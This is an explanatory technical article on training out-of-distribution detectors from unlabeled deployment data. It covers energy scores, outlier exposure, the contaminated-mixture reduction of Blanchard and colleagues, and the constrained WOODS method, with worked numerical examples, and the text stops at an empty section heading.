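# Learning Out-of-Distribution Detectors from Unlabeled Deployment Data

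## Detectors, curated outliers and the deployment mixture

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can abstain instead of guessing. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, while OOD inputs come from a different one and usually belong to a class that is not on the list. Researchers have built detectors from ID data alone, and from ID data plus a curated collection of outliers. A line of work that took shape in 2022 uses the unlabeled inputs that a classifier receives after deployment. Most of these inputs are ID and some are OOD, but they are not marked as either.

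A standard classifier cannot answer "none of the above". It computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, so even a meaningless input has all its probability divided among the known classes. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy". Its balanced accuracy (the average of its per-class accuracies) was 93.4%. Shah then tested it on cars and flowers, and its confidence was worse than chance at distinguishing leaves from either. A random leaf received higher confidence than a random car 48% of the time, and higher than a random flower 42% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%.

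### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

A detector has two parts, a score and a threshold. The score is a single number that says how familiar an input looks, and the detector accepts the input if the number clears the threshold. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives this definition for detectors that sit on top of a finished classifier, and most of the field uses it. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. Write f_1(x), …, f_K(x) for the classifier's raw outputs for its K classes on input x. Then

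E(x) = −log( exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x) ).

Energy is low for inputs that resemble the classifier's training data. It improves on softmax confidence because it depends on the overall level of the raw outputs, which softmax discards. Raw outputs of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) give identical softmax probabilities because the differences between outputs are the same, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in two real images, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number from the SVHN dataset. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart to set a threshold between them.

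Two measures summarize how well a score works, and a made-up example illustrates both. It has 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. Each input's score is its negative energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. One ID input scores 4. The other nineteen score between 7 and 12, with four below 9 and fifteen above 9. The OOD inputs score 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower values are better. Here a threshold of 7 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, the one that scored 9, so FPR95 is 20%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts.

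AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, so a score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Here there are 100 pairs. The ID input has the more ID-like score in all 40 pairs with the OOD inputs at 2 and 3, in 38 of the 40 with those at 5 and 6, and in 15 of the 20 with the one at 9. The total is 93 of 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.93.

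The two measures can disagree. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on their CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 on SVHN improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though their frequency matters to anyone running the classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It accepts 855 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs. It abstains on 80 OOD inputs and 45 ID inputs, so more than a third of its abstentions are mistakes.

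The energy score takes almost no extra computation, but it is limited by what the classifier failed to learn. It barely helped on the apple-leaf network, where Shah measured an AUROC of 0.516 for cars and 0.404 for flowers. Failures like this are the usual argument for showing the network some outliers during training.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the ordinary classification loss on labeled ID data and added a second loss on a separate, curated set of outliers. The second loss trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on outliers, which means 10% each when there are ten classes. A weight λ (0.5 in their image experiments) balances the two losses. For CIFAR classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of images scraped from the web, as the training outliers and tested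 on kinds of outlier not included in training. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their FPR95 figures are not comparable with the ones used here because they count OOD as the positive class, but this choice does not affect AUROC. Liu and colleagues later developed an energy-based version that penalizes ID inputs with energy above one margin and outliers with energy below another.

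Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, raise two objections to this approach. They argue that outliers collected offline may not resemble those that appear in deployment, in which case the detector may miss the inputs it is meant to catch. They add that it takes work to make sure the outlier set contains no ID inputs.

Evidence supports the complaint that curated outliers may not resemble those met in deployment, but does not settle it. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on a detector for settings that include text, acknowledges that training outliers fully indicative of those met later are hard to find, and describes the large, diverse outlier set as a stand-in. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that detector performance can vary significantly with the outlier set researchers pick for tuning.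 Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that adding Gaussian noise to in-distribution images did not produce useful outliers, and that a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as its outliers hardly improved.

However, the same team found that outliers can help even when they don't look like the test cases. A house-number classifier learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. Similarly, in Shah's experiments, 1,600 assorted images from ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool image classifiers, raised the apple-leaf network's AUROC to 0.873 on cars and 0.826 on flowers. The benchmark figures below give some idea of how much performance is lost by using mismatched outliers instead of matched ones.

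Outliers need careful cleaning because an ID image left among them teaches the classifier to be unsure about one of its own classes. In *Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich removed the images that appear in the CIFAR datasets from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it. Their code repository also has a smaller set, 300K Random Images, from which they removed images of CIFAR classes, images of classes in two scene datasets (Places and LSUN), and images with divisive metadata. This work is tedious for classes like frogs and trucks, and for leaf diseases it would also take someone who can tell scab from rust.

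### The wild mixture

The proposal of Katz-Samuels and colleagues is to stop curating and use what the deployed classifier already receives. They call these unlabeled inputs wild data, and note that people can collect them "almost for free". The price is that wild data are impure. Their model of the impurity is Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964:

P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out.

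Here P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out is the distribution of the OOD inputs that occur in deployment, and π is the mixture proportion. Each wild input comes from P_out with probability π and from P_in otherwise. If π is 0.1, then 10,000 wild inputs contain about 1,000 OOD inputs, mixed in with about 9,000 ID ones. The wild data contain no OOD inputs if π is 0, while at π = 1 every wild input comes from P_out, and training on them is outlier exposure with an ideal outlier set.

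The learner starts with two datasets: the labeled ID inputs used to train the classifier, and the unlabeled wild inputs. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that the wild inputs are not marked as ID or OOD. Usually π is unknown too. Running ordinary outlier exposure on the wild data would therefore train the classifier to be uncertain about all 10,000 inputs, including the 9,000 it should recognize.

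The formula also assumes that the ordinary part of the wild data follows the same distribution P_in as the training data. Suppose the orchard's camera gets dirty and its pictures blur. A blurred photograph of scab still shows a known class, so the classifier should still label it, but the photograph no longer comes from P_in. This kind of change is called a covariate shift, and the two-part mixture does not account for it.

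OOD inputs at test time come from the same P_out that contaminated the wild data in the stationary setting, and from a different distribution in the non-stationary setting. Suppose the OOD images in the orchard's wild data show blossom. The setting is stationary if later OOD images also show blossom. If they show ladders and crates by autumn, the setting is non-stationary, and whatever the detector learned about blossom has to carry over to them. The case for wild data over curated outliers is strongest in the stationary setting, because the training outliers there match the later ones by definition.

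### The standard benchmark

Nearly all the measurements in this field come from one protocol, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues set up to test WOODS, their method of training on the whole mixture under constraints. The ID data is either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images. The protocol uses 25,000 of these images, with labels, as the ID training set and the other 25,000, without labels, as the ID part of the wild mixture.

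The OOD inputs come from five other image collections: SVHN (house numbers), Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns), Places365 (scenes), and two versions of the scene collection LSUN, one cropped and one resized. Each collection has its own experiment. For SVHN in the stationary setting, the experimenters train a detector on a mixture of CIFAR and SVHN images, then test it on the 30% of SVHN that they set aside. They divide the rest of SVHN between training and validation. Validation here means choosing settings using known outliers, which a real deployment would not have. In the non-stationary setting, the outliers in the mixture come from 300K Random Images, while the tests still use the five collections.

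The network is a Wide ResNet-40-2, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the standard width. Training starts from a classifier already trained on CIFAR, to mimic a deployed model. Each step uses 128 labeled ID images and 128 wild ones, and each wild image is an outlier with probability π. At π = 0.1, that is about 13 outliers per batch. Even when π is small, the network can train on many different outliers over 100 passes through the data, because π sets only how often outliers appear.

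Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried values of π from 0.05 to 1 and used 0.1 for their main comparison. Du and colleagues adopted the same protocol, with π = 0.1, for SAL, which filters candidate outliers from the mixture before training on them. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, also follow the protocol but set π to 0.5, and they mix the data once for the whole dataset instead of batch by batch. Their scores aren't directly comparable with results at π = 0.1, since half of their wild data are outliers.

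The protocol lets us check roughly how much resemblance matters. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for outlier exposure trained with different outliers, and for plain softmax confidence as a comparison. The last column is the average over the five test collections. All figures are from Katz-Samuels and colleagues.

| Outliers in training | OOD share of the unlabeled data (π) | SVHN | Places365 | Average of five |
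|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | – | 84.6% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| 300K Random Images | 1.0 | 46.5% | 55.7% | 45.0% |
| 300K Random Images | 0.1 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 73.6% |
| Same collection as the test | 0.1 | 1.6% | 60.2% | 18.9% |

Clean but mismatched outliers cut the average error from 79.9% to 45.0%. Matched outliers cut it to 18.9%, even though nine in ten of the supposed outliers were ordinary CIFAR images. The matched runs trained for 100 passes and the mismatched ones for 50, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on SVHN. On Places365, however, the clean, mismatched set did slightly better than the matched but contaminated one. When the outliers were both mismatched and contaminated, outlier exposure did little better than a classifier that had never seen an outlier.

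## Why a contaminated sample can replace pure outliers

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proved that a learner can train on wild data without knowing which inputs are outliers, and that in principle the detector is no worse for it. The learner has a sample of ID inputs and a sample of wild data, but doesn't know π or the distributions P_in and P_out. The goal is a detector that accepts as few OOD inputs as possible while rejecting at most a share α of ID inputs, where α is called the ID error limit. Minimizing one error rate under a cap on the other is known in statistics as Neyman-Pearson classification.

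The learner has no pure OOD sample, so it can't be trained directly to separate ID from OOD data. Blanchard and colleagues instead train it to separate the ID sample from the whole wild sample. They show that the best detector for this task is also the best for separating ID from OOD.

### Counting acceptances

Let A_in, A_out and A_wild be the shares of ID, OOD and wild inputs that a detector accepts. Every wild input is either ID or OOD, so

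A_wild = (1 − π)A_in + πA_out.

If two detectors both accept 95% of ID inputs, the first term is the same for both, so any difference in A_wild must come from A_out. The detector that accepts fewer wild inputs therefore also accepts fewer OOD inputs. The learner can estimate A_in from its ID sample and A_wild from its wild sample, so it doesn't need to measure A_out.

With π = 0.1, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% of wild inputs. A perfect detector with the same ID acceptance accepts 85.5%. The learner only has to minimize wild acceptance while keeping ID acceptance at 95%, which doesn't require knowing the 85.5% minimum in advance.

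The actual constraint is an inequality, because the detector may reject *at most* α of ID inputs, but the detector that minimizes wild acceptance always rejects exactly α. This follows from an assumption by Blanchard and colleagues that, for every α, the set of available detectors contains one that rejects exactly α of ID inputs and does as well on OOD inputs as any detector within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and a detector rejects only 3% of ID inputs. The set then also contains a detector that rejects 5%, which accepts fewer ID inputs and no more OOD inputs, so its wild acceptance is lower.

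### The same argument as a ratio of densities

A second route to the result explains why π drops out. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about statistical tests, says that the best detector at any α ranks inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) and rejects those above a cutoff. Here p_out and p_in are the densities of the two distributions, meaning how common inputs like x are in each. For ID against wild, the ratio to rank by is

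p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x).

The right-hand side is a linear function of p_out/p_in with slope π. When π > 0, it increases with p_out/p_in, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. The cutoff that rejects a share α of ID inputs therefore rejects the same inputs under either ratio.

Suppose one kind of picture makes up 2% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, and another kind makes up 10% of ID inputs and 1% of OOD inputs. With π = 0.1, the first kind makes up 3.8% of the wild data, which is 1.9 times its ID share, and the second makes up 9.1%, which is 0.91 times its ID share. With π = 0.01, the ratios are 1.09 and 0.991. These are much closer together, but the first kind still looks more suspicious because its ratio is higher.

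Wild data can also reveal OOD inputs that resemble ID inputs, which ID data alone can't. A detector built only from ID data typically rejects inputs where p_in is low. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur. If a new leaf disease looks much like a common old one, its pictures fall where p_in is high, and such a detector accepts them. The wild data, however, will contain more pictures of that kind than expected from the ID data.

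### What a small share costs

The ranking stays the same for any positive π, but only if the learner knows the densities exactly. With a finite sample, the learner has to detect the surplus despite sampling noise.

In the example above, the mediocre and perfect detectors' wild acceptance rates differed by 2 percentage points. A rate near 87.5% measured on 1,000 wild inputs has a standard error of √(0.875 × 0.125 / 1,000), or about 1 point. The gap is about twice that, so it is barely detectable. Testing both detectors on the same 1,000 inputs helps a lot if they reject the same ID inputs, because those rejections cancel in the difference. If their ID mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is still about 1 point.

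With π = 0.01, the two detectors accept 94.25% and 94.05% of wild inputs. The gap has shrunk to 0.2 points while the standard error is still 0.7, so 1,000 inputs provide almost no evidence about which detector is better. The learner would need about 50,000 wild inputs to distinguish the two as clearly as before. It also has to choose among many detectors, some of which will look good by luck.

Errors in the ID constraint also grow as π shrinks. Suppose that a detector exceeds its ID error limit by ε, and that its wild acceptance is above the best achievable by L. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its OOD acceptance is then above the best achievable by at most

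(L + (1 − π)ε) / π.

If L and ε are both 1 point, the bound is 19 points at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01 it is 199 points, which guarantees nothing. So when π is small, the ID sample needs to be large as well as the wild one.

Their experiments on 18 standard two-class datasets show the decline. For each dataset, they treated one class as ID and the other as novel, then compared a detector trained to separate ID data from unlabeled data with one trained only on ID data. Both detectors used kernel density estimation, which estimates a density by smoothing the sample. The table gives AUROC for three of the datasets.

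| Dataset | ID data only | Unlabeled data, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twonorm (20 features) | 0.915 | 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.931 | 0.480 |
| splice (60 features) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| heart (13 features) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |

The ID-only detector assumes that novelties are evenly spread. On the splice dataset, this assumption fails so badly that the detector does worse than chance, and unlabeled data help even at π = 0.1. On the heart dataset, unlabeled data hurt at π = 0.2 and below, probably in large part because the sample was small. Judging by the dataset sizes, the unlabeled heart sample at π = 0.1 had about 30 records, three of them novel, while the twonorm sample had about 1,900. The optimality result holds in the limit of large samples, so it was little help with three outliers. Over all 18 datasets, the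 ID-only detector ranked higher on average at π = 0.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

At π = 0 the wild data are simply more ID data, so the learner has to separate two samples from the same distribution, and AUROC values near 0.5 are expected. As a hedge, Blanchard and colleagues propose adding artificial points, spread uniformly over the input space, to the unlabeled sample. These points make the detector fall back on rejecting low-density inputs when there are no real novelties, and have little influence when real novelties are plentiful. Adding as many artificial points as there were unlabeled ones raised AUROC on heart at π = 0 from 0.506 to 0.759. Uniform points are easy to generate for 13 features, but for photographs they would look like static, which doesn't resemble the OOD inputs people worry about.

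### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the ID part of the wild data matches the training data. If it doesn't, A_in on the training sample is no longer the A_in in the mixture formula, and the cancellation fails. In density terms, anything more common in deployment than in training raises p_wild/p_in, whether or not it belongs to a new class. If the orchard's camera blurs, blurred pictures of scab become more common than they were in training, and the detector learns to reject them. The wild data alone are not enough to distinguish this drift from a real novelty, and deployment data often drift this way.

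A few OOD inputs in the *training* sample do less damage. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, worked out the case in which both samples are mixtures, for particle physicists who want to separate jets produced by quarks from jets produced by gluons and have no pure sample of either. If the reference sample contains a share ρ of OOD inputs, the ratio becomes

((1 − π) + πr) / ((1 − ρ) + ρr), with r = p_out/p_in,

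and this still rises with r whenever π is greater than ρ. The ranking therefore survives some stray ladders among the leaf photographs. The threshold is less safe, because accepting 95% of a contaminated reference sample isn't the same as accepting 95% of ID inputs. Metodiev and colleagues accordingly need a small sample with known proportions to set theirs.

The finite-sample guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues requires independent draws within each sample and between the two. Frames from deployed cameras are not independent. If 1,000 wild pictures are really 20 bursts of 50 near-identical frames, they carry about as much information as 20 pictures. The standard error in the earlier example then rises from 1 point to about 7, which is too large to detect the 2-point gap. The CIFAR benchmark avoids this problem by drawing its images at random, which makes it easier than most deployments.

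**The detector is flexible, but not flexible enough to memorize.** If the set of detectors is too simple, it may contain no good one, and the reduction will only find the best of the poor ones. Too much flexibility is the more serious danger for neural networks. A network could memorize the training data, accepting all 25,000 labeled CIFAR images and rejecting all 25,000 wild ones. It would have perfect measured scores, with 100% ID acceptance and zero wild acceptance, but might still be useless on new images.

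Blanchard and colleagues exclude memorization by limiting the VC dimension V of the set of detectors. This is the largest number of points that the set can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. With n wild inputs and m ID inputs, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OOD acceptance exceeds the best achievable in the set by at most a constant times

(ε_n + ε_m) / π, where ε_k = √((V log k + log(1/δ)) / k).

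The error terms shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the same bound when π is ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much data. For a large network, V is so big that the bound guarantees nothing. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved a similar bound for WOODS with a finer measure of flexibility, but they acknowledge that this measure is also trivial for networks able to fit random labels. They point to features of their training that constrain the network, namely a penalty on large weights, a small learning rate from a pretrained start, and, they conjecture, the need to keep classifying correctly.

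There is some direct evidence that networks learn to flag the new images before they mislabel the familiar ones. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) took a classifier trained on the house-number digits 0 to 4 and fine-tuned it on its labeled data plus an unlabeled set that also contained the digits 5 to 9, with every unlabeled image given the same arbitrary label. The network fitted that label on the new digits early and on the familiar digits much later, since on most familiar digits the label contradicted what it had already learned. If training stops in between, when accuracy on held-out ID images begins to fall, the network has fitted the label on the new digits but on few of the familiar ones. They prove a version of this for a two-layer network on data that form tidy clusters.

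Early stopping does not always make the plain reduction work, though. Țifrea and colleagues also trained a simple ID-versus-unlabeled classifier with early stopping, on unlabeled sets that were half OOD. Its AUROC was 1.00 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. On harder tasks, where half of a dataset's classes were ID and the other half were OOD, its AUROC was 0.85 for CIFAR-10, 0.81 for house numbers and 0.66 for CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble of classifiers that never saw the unlabeled data scored 0.80, 0.92 and 0.78. The theoretically optimal method therefore did worse than the ensemble on house numbers and CIFAR-100, even with a generous π of 0.5.

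### Why the ID constraint has to be there

Without the constraint, rejecting every input would minimize wild acceptance. A_wild and A_out would both fall to zero, but the classifier would never return a prediction.

A penalty can replace the constraint, but its weight is hard to choose. If the learner minimizes A_wild − wA_in, where w is the weight on accepting ID inputs, the best detector accepts an input exactly when p_wild/p_in is below w. That ratio never falls below 1 − π, so at π = 0.1 any weight up to 0.9 leads to rejecting everything. A weight of 1 accepts the inputs for which p_out is smaller than p_in, whatever π is, but the share of ID inputs it rejects depends on how much the two distributions overlap. That share could be 1% or 30%, and it is known only after training. An explicit α fixes the share in advance, and ID data are enough to check it.

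Outlier exposure has no such limit, so on the raw mixture it also makes the classifier less sure of ID inputs. Suppose there are ten classes, π = 0.1, and the second loss has its usual weight of 0.5. For an ID image whose class is unmistakable, the labeled data pull the predicted probability of that class toward 100% with weight 1, and the wild data pull it toward 10% with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The combined loss is lowest at (1 + 0.045)/1.45, or 72%. An ID image that could equally be either of two classes gets 38% for each. A pure OOD image gets 10% for every class, so the ideal classifier can still tell the groups apart, but the gap between them is smaller, and most of the second loss's weight falls on ID images, where it counteracts the first loss.

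Measurements by Katz-Samuels and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images as the outliers and tested it on images from the same collection. FPR95 was 44.3% with pure outliers. With contaminated samples, it rose to 72.2% at π = 0.1 and 75.3% at π = 0.05. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 76.0% for the original classifier to 75.0% with pure outliers and 73.5% at π = 0.1. Some of the drop in performance at low π comes from having fewer outliers per batch, which would hurt any method.

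### Two neighboring problems

Research on positive-unlabeled learning had reached much of this with a different goal, an ordinary two-class classifier. The learner has examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabeled mixture of both classes. ID inputs correspond to the positives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes and wanted to find the ones it was missing, but there was no list of proteins that don't belong in it. They assumed that the labeled positives are a random selection of all positives, and showed that a classifier trained to predict whether an example is labeled gives the probability that it is positive, multiplied by a constant c, the share of positives that are labeled. If c is 0.2 and the classifier outputs 0.15, the probability that the example is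 positive is 0.75.

Dividing by a constant doesn't change a ranking, so Elkan and Noto note that the uncorrected classifier is enough for ranking. Probabilities require c, which depends on how common positives are in the unlabeled data, the unknown π. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem because they want only a yes-or-no decision at a fixed ID error rate, and the ID sample alone sets that threshold. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), states the same equivalence in terms of recall, the share of positives that a classifier finds. At a fixed recall, training on labeled against unlabeled data is equivalent to training on the true classes.

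Learning with augmented classes requires a single classifier that outputs either one of the K known classes or "novel". *Learning with Augmented Class by Exploiting Unlabeled Data* (Da, Yu and Zhou, 2014) gives the example of a system trained on dogs, fish and birds that is then shown a tiger. The method assumes that wide, sparsely populated gaps separate the classes, and does not use the mixture formula. It uses the unlabeled data to find the gaps, then draws a boundary around each known class in the gap closest to it. An input outside every boundary is classified as novel. This method, too, needs a safeguard against a degenerate solution, in this case a constraint that prevents it from putting all the unlabeled data on one side of a boundary.

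Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, later rearranged the mixture formula to πp_out = p_wild − (1 − π)p_in. This lets them estimate the error of a (K + 1)-class classifier without labeled examples of the novel class, though they have to estimate π to do the subtraction. Their derivation covered one family of losses, and *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) extended it to any multi-class loss.

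A classifier that abstains on OOD inputs also outputs either a known class or a refusal, but the two approaches can favor very different classifiers. Zhang and colleagues minimize the overall error rate, which counts every mistake equally. At π = 0.01, a classifier that never flags an input as novel adds only 1 percentage point to that rate, while one that catches every OOD input but wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs adds almost 5. Minimizing overall error therefore favors the first classifier, whereas the Neyman-Pearson criterion with α at 5% favors the second, however rare the novelties are.

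## Constrained training on the whole mixture: WOODS

WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision", applies the ID-versus-wild reduction to deep networks. Katz-Samuels and colleagues take a classifier that is already deployed and train it further, so that it accepts as few wild inputs as possible while staying within two limits:

minimize the share of wild inputs accepted,
subject to: share of ID inputs rejected ≤ α, and classification error on ID inputs ≤ κ.

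The objective and the first limit come from Blanchard and colleagues. WOODS adds the limit κ because it uses one network for both classification and detection, and training that improves the detector could otherwise ruin the classifier.

WOODS treats every wild image as one to reject, including the 90% that are ordinary CIFAR images when π = 0.1. It does not try to find the outliers in the wild data.

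### From counts to a loss on the energy

WOODS detects out-of-distribution inputs by thresholding the energy score at zero, accepting an input if E(x) ≤ 0 and rejecting it otherwise. An ordinary classifier's energies don't fall on both sides of zero. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number that Liu and colleagues compared had energies of −11.19 and −7.11, so a threshold of zero would accept both.

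Training can fix this without disturbing the classification, because energy depends on the overall level of the raw outputs, which softmax discards. Subtracting 9 from all ten outputs leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises both energies by 9, to −2.19 and 1.89, so zero now falls between them. The detector can use the overall level while the classifier uses the differences between outputs. They can still interfere with each other in the earlier layers, all of which they share.

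Counts are a poor training signal, however. A tiny change to the network's weights usually changes no decision at all, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the count with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a positive slope w, this gives each input two losses:

acceptance loss = σ(−wE(x)), close to 1 if the detector firmly accepts x,
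rejection loss = σ(wE(x)), close to 1 if the detector firmly rejects x.

WOODS trains the model to minimize the mean acceptance loss over the wild inputs, while keeping the mean rejection loss over ID inputs at or below α and the mean classification loss at or below κ. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

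Equation 9, the paper's version of this problem, has the two signs reversed. With a positive w, the printed equation would train the network to give wild inputs low energy and ID inputs high energy, but according to the text, ID inputs should have negative energy. The equation fits the text only if w is negative. This looks like a notation slip, not a flaw in the method. In the slides for their conference talk, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the energy score as "higher for ID samples", and the printed signs are right under that opposite convention. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares two authors with WOODS, restates the loss with the signs used here.

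The network learns the slope w along with its other parameters. A steep slope makes the sigmoid resemble the original count, but the gradient nearly vanishes away from zero. At an energy of −7, for example, the gradient is about 0.001 with w = 1 and 0.022 with w = 0.1. A gentle slope gives more inputs a useful gradient, but it makes the limit α harder to meet. With w = 0.1, even an ID image with an energy of −11 has a rejection loss of 0.25, which is five times the limit if α = 0.05.

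Limiting the mean loss only loosely limits the share of ID inputs rejected. A rejected input has positive energy and so a rejection loss above 0.5, so the share rejected can be at most twice the mean loss. A mean of 0.05 therefore allows up to 10% of ID inputs to be rejected. But the mean can also exceed 0.05 when no ID inputs are rejected. If every ID image had an energy of −2.9 and w were 1, the detector would accept them all and still narrowly exceed the limit. The benchmark results don't reflect this discrepancy because FPR95 resets the threshold to accept exactly 95% of ID inputs. Anyone deploying the detector would also need to reset the threshold, using held-out ID data.

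### Learning how hard to enforce the limits

Gradient descent minimizes a single number, so the limits have to become weighted penalties. In the earlier penalty example, where π = 0.1, a weight below 0.9 leads the network to reject familiar inputs. The right weight depends on π, which is unknown, and on how much the two distributions overlap.

WOODS adjusts the weight during training with the augmented Lagrangian method, an established technique for constrained optimization that dates from 1969. Let u be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit, negative if the loss is below it. The penalty is

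ψ(u) = λu + (β/2)u² if λ + βu ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise.

Here λ is a multiplier that adapts during training, and β is a weight that sets how steeply the penalty grows. The slope of this curve determines how strongly training enforces the limit, and it equals λ + βu, or zero on the flat part.

For illustration, suppose λ = 0.2, β = 10 and α = 0.05. If the mean rejection loss is 0.08, it exceeds the limit by u = 0.03. Then λ + βu = 0.5, which is positive, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.03² = 0.0105. If the mean loss is 0.02, it is below the limit and u = −0.03. Then λ + βu = −0.1, so the second formula applies and the penalty is −0.2²/20 = −0.002. This value doesn't depend on u, so lowering the loss further doesn't reduce the penalty.

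The training loop has two speeds. At each step, the algorithm takes one batch of labeled ID images and one of wild images, and computes

batch loss = mean acceptance loss on the wild batch + ψ for the ID limit + ψ for the classification limit.

It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights. Each limit has its own λ and β, which stay fixed for the whole epoch, meaning one pass through the data. At the end of the epoch the algorithm updates them:

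1. It moves each λ in the direction that increases the penalty. On the first branch, λ grows by a step size times u, so a violated limit gains weight and a satisfied one loses some. On the flat branch, λ shrinks by the step size times λ/β.
2. It checks each loss over the full ID training set. If the loss exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, the algorithm multiplies that limit's β by a factor γ greater than 1. It never lowers β again.

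Continuing with the made-up numbers, suppose that ID and OOD inputs are easy to separate, so the two forces conflict only on the ID images in the wild data. The pull λ + βu is 0.5, which is less than 0.9, so the network keeps rejecting ID inputs until the pull reaches 0.9, at u = 0.07. With a step size of 1, λ then rises to 0.27. The mean loss is 0.12, which exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance of 0.05, so the penalty weight β is multiplied by γ = 1.5 and rises to 15. In the next epoch the forces balance at u = 0.042, which is within the tolerance, so β stays the same. After that, λ continues to rise toward 0.9 and the violation shrinks toward zero. None of these steps requires the value of π.

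The multiplier keeps β moderate. Without it, reducing the violation to 0.001 would take a β of 900. The penalty would then curve so sharply that ordinary gradient steps overshoot, a problem known as ill-conditioning. Using multipliers alone would not work either, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues note, because that method is specific to convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

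Computing the penalty on batches makes the method an approximation. If 5% of ID images fall on the wrong side of the threshold, a batch of 128 will contain about six of them on average, but some batches will have ten and others two. Because the penalty is convex, batches with more errors raise it more than batches with fewer errors lower it, so the average batch loss that the network minimizes is an upper bound on the loss over the full data. WOODS also isn't guaranteed to find the best network within the limits, because the usual convergence theory for the augmented Lagrangian method assumes convex functions, and a neural network's losses aren't convex in its weights.

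In practice it does get close to satisfying them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues plot the excess over the ID limit during training, and it falls to zero within the tolerance. Their settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| ID error limit α | 0.05 |
| Tolerance before β grows | 0.05 |
| Classification limit κ | twice the pretrained classifier's loss |
| Growth factor γ for β | 1.1 or 1.5 |
| Step size for λ | 0.1, 1 or 2 |
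| Learning rate for the network | 0.001, halved after 50%, 75% and 90% of training |

The tolerance is as large as α, so the mean rejection loss can settle at 0.10 without β increasing. The classification limit is also fairly loose, since it lets the cross-entropy double. Doubling it squares the typical probability of the correct class, so a classifier that started at 98% could fall to about 96%, and one that started at 90% could fall to 81%. Within that limit there may be no pressure to improve classification, because the objective contains no classification term.

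### The guarantee

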